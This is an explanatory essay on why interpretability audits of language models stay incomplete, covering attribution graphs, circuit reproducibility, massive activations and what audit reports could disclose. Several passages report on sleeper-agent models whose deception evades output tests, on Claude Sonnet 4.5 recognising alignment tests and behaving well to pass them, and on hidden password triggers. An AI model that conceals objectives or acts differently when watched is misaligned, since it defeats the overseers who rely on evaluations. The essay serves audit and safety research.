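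Freezing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the computation, and neither score reflects this omission. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at another "Aunt". An induction head attends to the name after the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" influenced the prediction, but not why the head attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases in which the graphs were "essentially useless", although their method dates from March 2025.

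Attribution graphs treat attention patterns and normalisation divisors as fixed, so they are poorly suited to many of the critical components that lack an interpretable function. Massive activations affect the rest of the model mainly by attracting attention and changing the normalisation divisor, and entropy neurons also work through that divisor. A graph can't show these effects even if its completeness score is perfect.

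The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude Haiku 3.5 has features for being unable to answer a question, and other features suppress them when the model recognises the name in the question. To explain why the model makes up an answer, researchers may need to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. One layer after a change, the responses of the original model and its frozen copy had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

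Attribution graphs have a further weakness if an autoencoder uses only a fixed number of features at a time, as many do. Karl Li found that setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard graph holds that selection fixed. When Li also predicted the new selection, the median error in the predicted feature values fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But on a test of subject–verb agreement, these more accurate feature values gave worse predictions of the model's output.

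In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude Haiku 3.5. By their rough estimate, the resulting graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One of those examples shows why a failure to find features is hard to interpret. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model activated features for words that could end the line, such as "rabbit", and changing these features changed the line's ending. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words, and their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

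### Would another search find the same circuit?

If a circuit is an established fact about a model, searching again on similar data should find roughly the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this with a popular family of automated methods that use gradients to estimate how much each connection between components matters. They studied three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each, they created 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, allowing repeats, and ran the search again on each one.

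They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The average similarity between circuits was 0.561. At that level, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72 of them. Circuits were more alike when the researchers generated new examples of the same kind (0.790) or reworded the prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable when the data is resampled. The average circuit in their experiment falls below that.

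Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. In one task, the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. For the instruction-trained Llama model, one group of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they were almost equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of examples.

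In the two-path example, if either path is enough, one search may find A and another B, and both circuits will be faithful although they share nothing. The disagreement is then a sign of incompleteness. Disagreement can also come from noise. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect varied from input to input by about half its average size. With the faster gradient estimates, the variation often exceeded the average.

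Some of the other results are weaker evidence of alternative mechanisms. On the indirect-object task, two settings gave circuits for the same Llama model that shared only one connection. But these circuits had only six and nine connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of examples, so they could easily differ because both are poor explanations. The Jaccard index also treats all connections as equally important, so circuits with low overlap might still share a stable core of important connections.

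The features that researchers use to describe circuits also vary between training runs. Delisle and Tan's remedy made an autoencoder's most important features much more reproducible, but only 44% to 68% of all features recurred in a second run.

### What audits look for

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list incompleteness among the open problems of interpretability. They explain that it is hard to measure because one would need to understand a model's whole computation to calculate what fraction of it an explanation leaves out. Existing scores avoid this problem by measuring something narrower, such as the margin on one task or the variance of one layer.

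Explanations of even very small networks have turned out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the method such networks learn. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader one.

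Researchers who audit a model with interpretability methods are usually trying to answer a narrower question than how the whole model works. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers had trained "sleeper agent" models, and standard tests of the models' outputs didn't reveal their deceptive behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that this behaviour was detectable from the models' activations. They were looking for a specific behaviour that they knew was there, and they didn't need to explain the rest of the model to find it.

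Barez and colleagues prioritise recall in audits, which is the share of existing problems that an audit finds. Researchers can measure recall when they have planted the problems themselves, but nobody knows how many problems an ordinary model has. High recall on planted problems therefore shows how well a method finds problems of that kind, but not how much of the model it has covered. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors also state what fraction of the model's behaviours, features or computations they examined.

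In one hypothetical example, a safety team examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that cause deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team could be wrong, because a feature with a harmless-sounding description could still contribute to deception, and the team would not have examined it.

Interpretability methods can also explain the least on the inputs an auditor cares about most. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for a program that searches for passwords, disguising the wording with misspellings and random capital letters. The model refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the refusal.

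## What can an audit conclude when critical components are unexplained?

Suppose an auditor inspects a model's internals and wants to report that the model has no hidden objective. Unexplained critical components seem to put that conclusion out of reach:

1. To rule out a behaviour, an audit must account for every part of the model that could produce it.
2. Some parts that the model depends on are unaccounted for.
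3. Therefore the audit can't rule the behaviour out.

Barez and colleagues describe a similar worry with a hypothetical audit that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, but such a circuit could be in the other 70%.

The first premise is true if "rule out" means "prove absent". But an auditor can account for a part without explaining it, by showing that the behaviour doesn't depend on how that part responds to the input. Even explaining every part might not be enough, because parts that look harmless one by one could do harm in combination.

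The second premise is also true. Nobody knows what the outlier dimensions in StableLM-2-12B do, and researchers still disagree about the purpose of massive activations. But our understanding would still be incomplete if someone explained every critical component, because current methods leave much more of a model unexplained than these few parts.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it concerns certainty. An audit that can't prove a behaviour absent may still make it less likely.

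### Testing whether a component acts as a constant

A component can be essential to everything a model does yet have no influence on when the model misbehaves. Similarly, no program runs without a computer's power supply, but inspecting the power supply won't reveal which programs are installed.

To check whether a component is like this, an auditor can fix it at a constant $a$ and compare the model's predictions with the original ones on every input $x$ in a test set $D$:

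$$\delta(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_a(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$P$ gives the intact model's probabilities for the next token, $P_a$ gives the probabilities with the component fixed, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between them. If $\delta(x)$ is zero for every input in $D$, the component's variation doesn't affect these probabilities on those inputs, so something else must determine why the model answers one prompt honestly and another dishonestly. The component may still be necessary for the dishonest answer, as it is for all the others.

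In practice, $\delta$ will be small but not zero. The auditor should report its largest value, since an average can hide a large change on a few inputs.

Massive activations come close to passing. Replacing them with their means left perplexity almost unchanged in all 17 models tested, though perplexity is an average and can hide changes on particular inputs.

The choice of inputs is a more serious limit. Sun, Chen and colleagues calculated their averages for LLaMA2-7B from 100 text sequences. If 100 randomly chosen inputs all pass the test, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Such a sample would almost certainly miss a phrase that occurs in one input per million. If an attacker has trained the model to respond to a secret password, even a huge sample of ordinary text probably won't contain that password.

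These "constants" are known to change on some inputs. In LLaMA2-7B, 113 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary don't produce massive activations at the start of a text. In Gemma-2-9B, the massive activations vanish if the usual opening marker is missing. Neither exception has any known connection to harmful behaviour, but a test on ordinary text would probably miss both.

One pair of massive activations in LLaMA2-7B occurs at the first full stop or line break, wherever that is in the input. Replacing each activation's value with its mean leaves the activation at the same token, so the test doesn't show whether later layers use its position.

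Backup components can also make the test misleading, because each may pass while another carries the signal. An auditor should therefore run the test again with all the passing components fixed at the same time.

A weight never varies, so the auditor has to test the activation that it helps to produce.

A stronger measure would be to leave the component fixed in the released model. It then couldn't respond to a trigger on any input, including those nobody tested, but the model might perform worse on unusual text. In the discussion of Nanda's post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a reader similarly suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, which would exclude any deception circuit in the remaining 0.1%.

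One reply was that no explanation had yet accounted for more than roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models it addressed. Another was that a supposedly understood part can carry unexplained information in the exact values of its activations. A fixed constant can't do that, so the idea is easier to defend for massive activations than for the features of a sparse autoencoder. It would still rule out only one of the places where a model could carry unexplained information.

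### Finding a problem and declaring that there is none

An auditor needs only one confirmed example to show that a model has a problem, but has to rule the problem out on every input to show that it is absent. The incompleteness argument therefore applies only to audits that conclude a problem is absent.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes a discovery that needed very little understanding of the model. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best such direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

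A finding like this needs checking, because altering activations can itself make a model behave strangely. Nanda and colleagues call distinguishing the two causes a core difficulty. An auditor could, for instance, subtract unrelated directions of the same length and see whether the rate rises as much. That takes more experiments, but it doesn't require explaining the rest of the model.

It is harder to conclude that a circuit is absent, and Barez and colleagues recommend limiting the claim to what the auditor examined. For example, instead of "no deception circuit exists", an auditor would write "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores". Absence is also hard to establish when the auditor studies a substitute for the model, such as one whose feed-forward blocks have been replaced by a transcoder. Two networks can give the same outputs by different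 methods, so a circuit could exist in the original and be missing from the substitute.

A clean audit is still evidence. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a certain problem, and let $r$ be the audit's recall, the chance that it finds the problem if there is one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that the problem exists despite a clean result is

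$$\frac{p\,(1-r)}{1 - p\,r}$$

With $p$ at 10%, a clean audit lowers the probability to 4.3% if recall is 60%, and to 0.6% if recall is 95%. If recall is zero, the probability stays at 10%.

Auditors can measure $r$ only for problems they planted themselves. Nanda is more hopeful that interpretability can show misalignment than that it can rule misalignment out, and he thinks a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. In terms of the formula, he expects $r$ to be low for the problems that matter most.

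### Components with small average effects

An auditor who wants to examine every component still has to choose which to examine first. There is no good reason to think that the most critical components are the most likely to produce harmful behaviour, so being critical is not enough reason to examine them first.

A component might matter only on the one input in 100,000 that contains a certain trigger. A ranking by average damage would place it among thousands of components that hardly matter.

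A better ranking would compare each component's effect on suspicious inputs with its effect on similar harmless ones. This requires examples of the suspected behaviour, which an auditor may not have. For example, an auditor looking for an unknown trigger can't measure the components' effects when the trigger is present.

Auditors still have a practical reason to look for critical components first. Massive activations can distort the results of sparse autoencoders, so an auditor who doesn't know where they are may misread those results.

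An audit could explain every critical component and still miss a dangerous one whose average effect is small. In this respect, small average effects strengthen the original argument. The reason to doubt an audit's claim that a model has no dangerous components is therefore the large number of unexamined parts, most of which look unimportant.

### How much understanding is enough?

Researchers disagree about whether to try to understand nearly everything in a model. Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that they should. He compares partial methods to debugging with print statements, which reveal a few facts at a time and can mislead, and full understanding to using a debugger. He also expects full understanding to carry over better to future models, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

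Gao says researchers can measure progress towards this goal, for example by replacing a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and checking whether the model still performs well. He admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest available measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

As evidence of progress, he cites circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours roughly as complex as the indirect-object task. The handmade circuit for that task in GPT-2 small had 26 whole attention heads. The new circuits also pass a somewhat harder test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average value over all the training text instead of over one task. But they come from models that Gao and his colleagues trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. He thinks extending the method to existing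 models should be feasible, and that this work could lead to an interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is attainable. Answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it invalidates the answer, which is the first premise of the incompleteness argument. The commenter had once hoped for answers that fell short of proof but were much more robust than those from partial methods. Self-repair and attention heads that lower the right answer's score made that seem less realistic.

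Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal and now judge methods by whether they help with specific tasks, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. They describe near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach", partly because sparse autoencoders still make substantial errors and self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret. They don't want ambitious work to stop entirely, but they think an additional researcher would usually achieve more on practical tasks.

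Their approach suits audits that look for particular problems, but it is less useful for ruling out all problems. Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious approach when the long-term aim is to guarantee that a harmful behaviour is absent. The two camps are therefore partly answering different questions. Neither claims that anyone can guarantee this today.

In a personal post, Nanda argues that without a major breakthrough, neither inspecting internals nor testing behaviour is likely to give highly reliable assurance that systems far more intelligent than people are safe. He asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough, and sees no clear way to tell. He still values interpretability as one of several safeguards, because a method that makes different mistakes from the others can catch some of what they miss. He also allows that large numbers of AI researchers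 might change these prospects in ways he can't predict.

The older post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is more sceptical, arguing that almost anything interpretability could be used for is probably easier without it, especially countering models that only pretend to be aligned. The Sonnet 4.5 case is evidence against the general claim, because the behavioural tests had stopped working and changing the model's activations partly repaired them.

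*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes a cautious middle position. It suggests that interpretability techniques, if "thorough enough", could help build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The other researchers disagree about how thorough the techniques would have to be.

### What governments ask for and what evaluators can check

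The question matters in practice if laws require evidence that only a near-complete audit could provide. Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that this is already happening. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. In their view, many of these presuppose evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape human control, while outside evaluators mostly supply behavioural tests.

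They argue that behavioural tests can't fill this gap, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model with no such objective. Such a test has a recall of zero in the formula above. They call a safety claim fragile, though not necessarily false, if independent evaluators can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

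Their evidence about what governments demand is weaker than their argument about testing. They describe SB-53 as requiring developers to publish a report on their assessment of catastrophic risks and to disclose serious incidents within 15 days. The demand for proof that no hidden objective exists is their own assumption about the law. They concede that regulators may deliberately ask for a documented process because proof is unattainable. They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

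The ratings are also inconsistent. By Seth and Sankarapu's definition, an entry should be green if evaluators already have the access that the accepted evidence requires. Yet they give amber ratings to several entries that accept purely behavioural evidence, which evaluators can produce. The ratings seem to reflect the evidence they think the claims deserve.

They don't think interpretability can close the gap yet either, and propose a voluntary trial. A developer would make a testable claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and support it with three kinds of internal evidence:

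- A probe that recognises the relevant prompts from the model's activations, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
- Components whose ablation makes the model refuse much less often.
- A comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training and wasn't there before.

An independent evaluator would repeat the tests inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights secret, and publish the result even if the tests failed. Seth and Sankarapu consider the probes and smaller ablation experiments feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They do not yet consider the full set of tests feasible for models with more than about 400 billion.

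Critical components could make the second test's result misleading. Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B would stop the model from refusing, but only because it could no longer write coherent text. The third test would probably reveal this mistake, since the chat version of LLaMA2-7B has its super weights in the same places as the original. Measuring the effect on unrelated tasks and repeating the ablation with average values instead of zeros would reveal it sooner.

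Seth and Sankarapu disagree with people who think better behavioural tests are enough, as they are in aviation. They argue that engineers know how aircraft tend to fail and within what limits they operate, which isn't true of advanced AI. Others prefer to rely on control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu welcome control but point out that it limits what a model can do without establishing what the model is like. This is a fair distinction, though a regulator who mainly wants to prevent harm might be satisfied with control.

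They think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioural evidence and merely look more scientific. They hope agreement among three kinds of evidence will make this less likely. If the trial fails, they want governments to demand narrower claims.

But the trial wouldn't test the claims that worry them most, such as "this model has no hidden objective," because it includes only claims that an evaluator can settle with a set of test prompts. A successful trial would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence about refusals, without answering the incompleteness argument.

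### What an audit report could disclose

Besides coverage, Barez and colleagues want auditors to report which tools they used and those tools' limits. Auditors could extend this advice to critical components by stating, for each one, the kind of ablation that revealed it, whether its value varies with the input, what explains it, and which data the tests used. The table below is a proposed disclosure that no existing standard requires. It includes head 10.7, which isn't critical, for contrast.

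| Component | Ablation and result | Varies with the input? | What explains it | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activations, LLaMA2-7B | Zero: the model collapses. Mean: no measurable harm | Values hardly vary; positions partly depend on the text | How they form is largely known; their purpose is disputed | Averages from 100 sequences; harm measured on WikiText and five tests |
| Super weight, Llama-7B | Zero: perplexity rises from 5.67 to 1,211 | The weight can't; nobody has tested its output at all tokens | It helps create a massive activation, which accounts for only part of the damage | One prompt to find it; harm measured on WikiText and seven tests |
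| Head 10.7, GPT-2 small | Mean, direct effect only: loss rises by about 0.01 | Yes | Copy suppression, which accounts for 76.9% of its direct effect | OpenWebText |

The table shows where an auditor should look next. The most useful experiment for the massive activations would be to repeat the mean replacement on rare and deliberately strange inputs. For the super weight, it would be to hold the weight's contribution constant at every token. Head 10.7 is the best explained of the three, but its output also depends on the text, so the unexplained 23.1% could matter on some inputs.

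A report should also describe how the auditor searched. "We found no other critical components" means little unless readers know whether the search covered combinations of components, such as the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Publishing the locations of critical components could help someone sabotage a model. For open models the added risk is small, because anyone with the weights can find a super weight by running a single prompt. Developers of closed models could give the details to an evaluator in confidence and publish only the kinds of components, the tests and the results.
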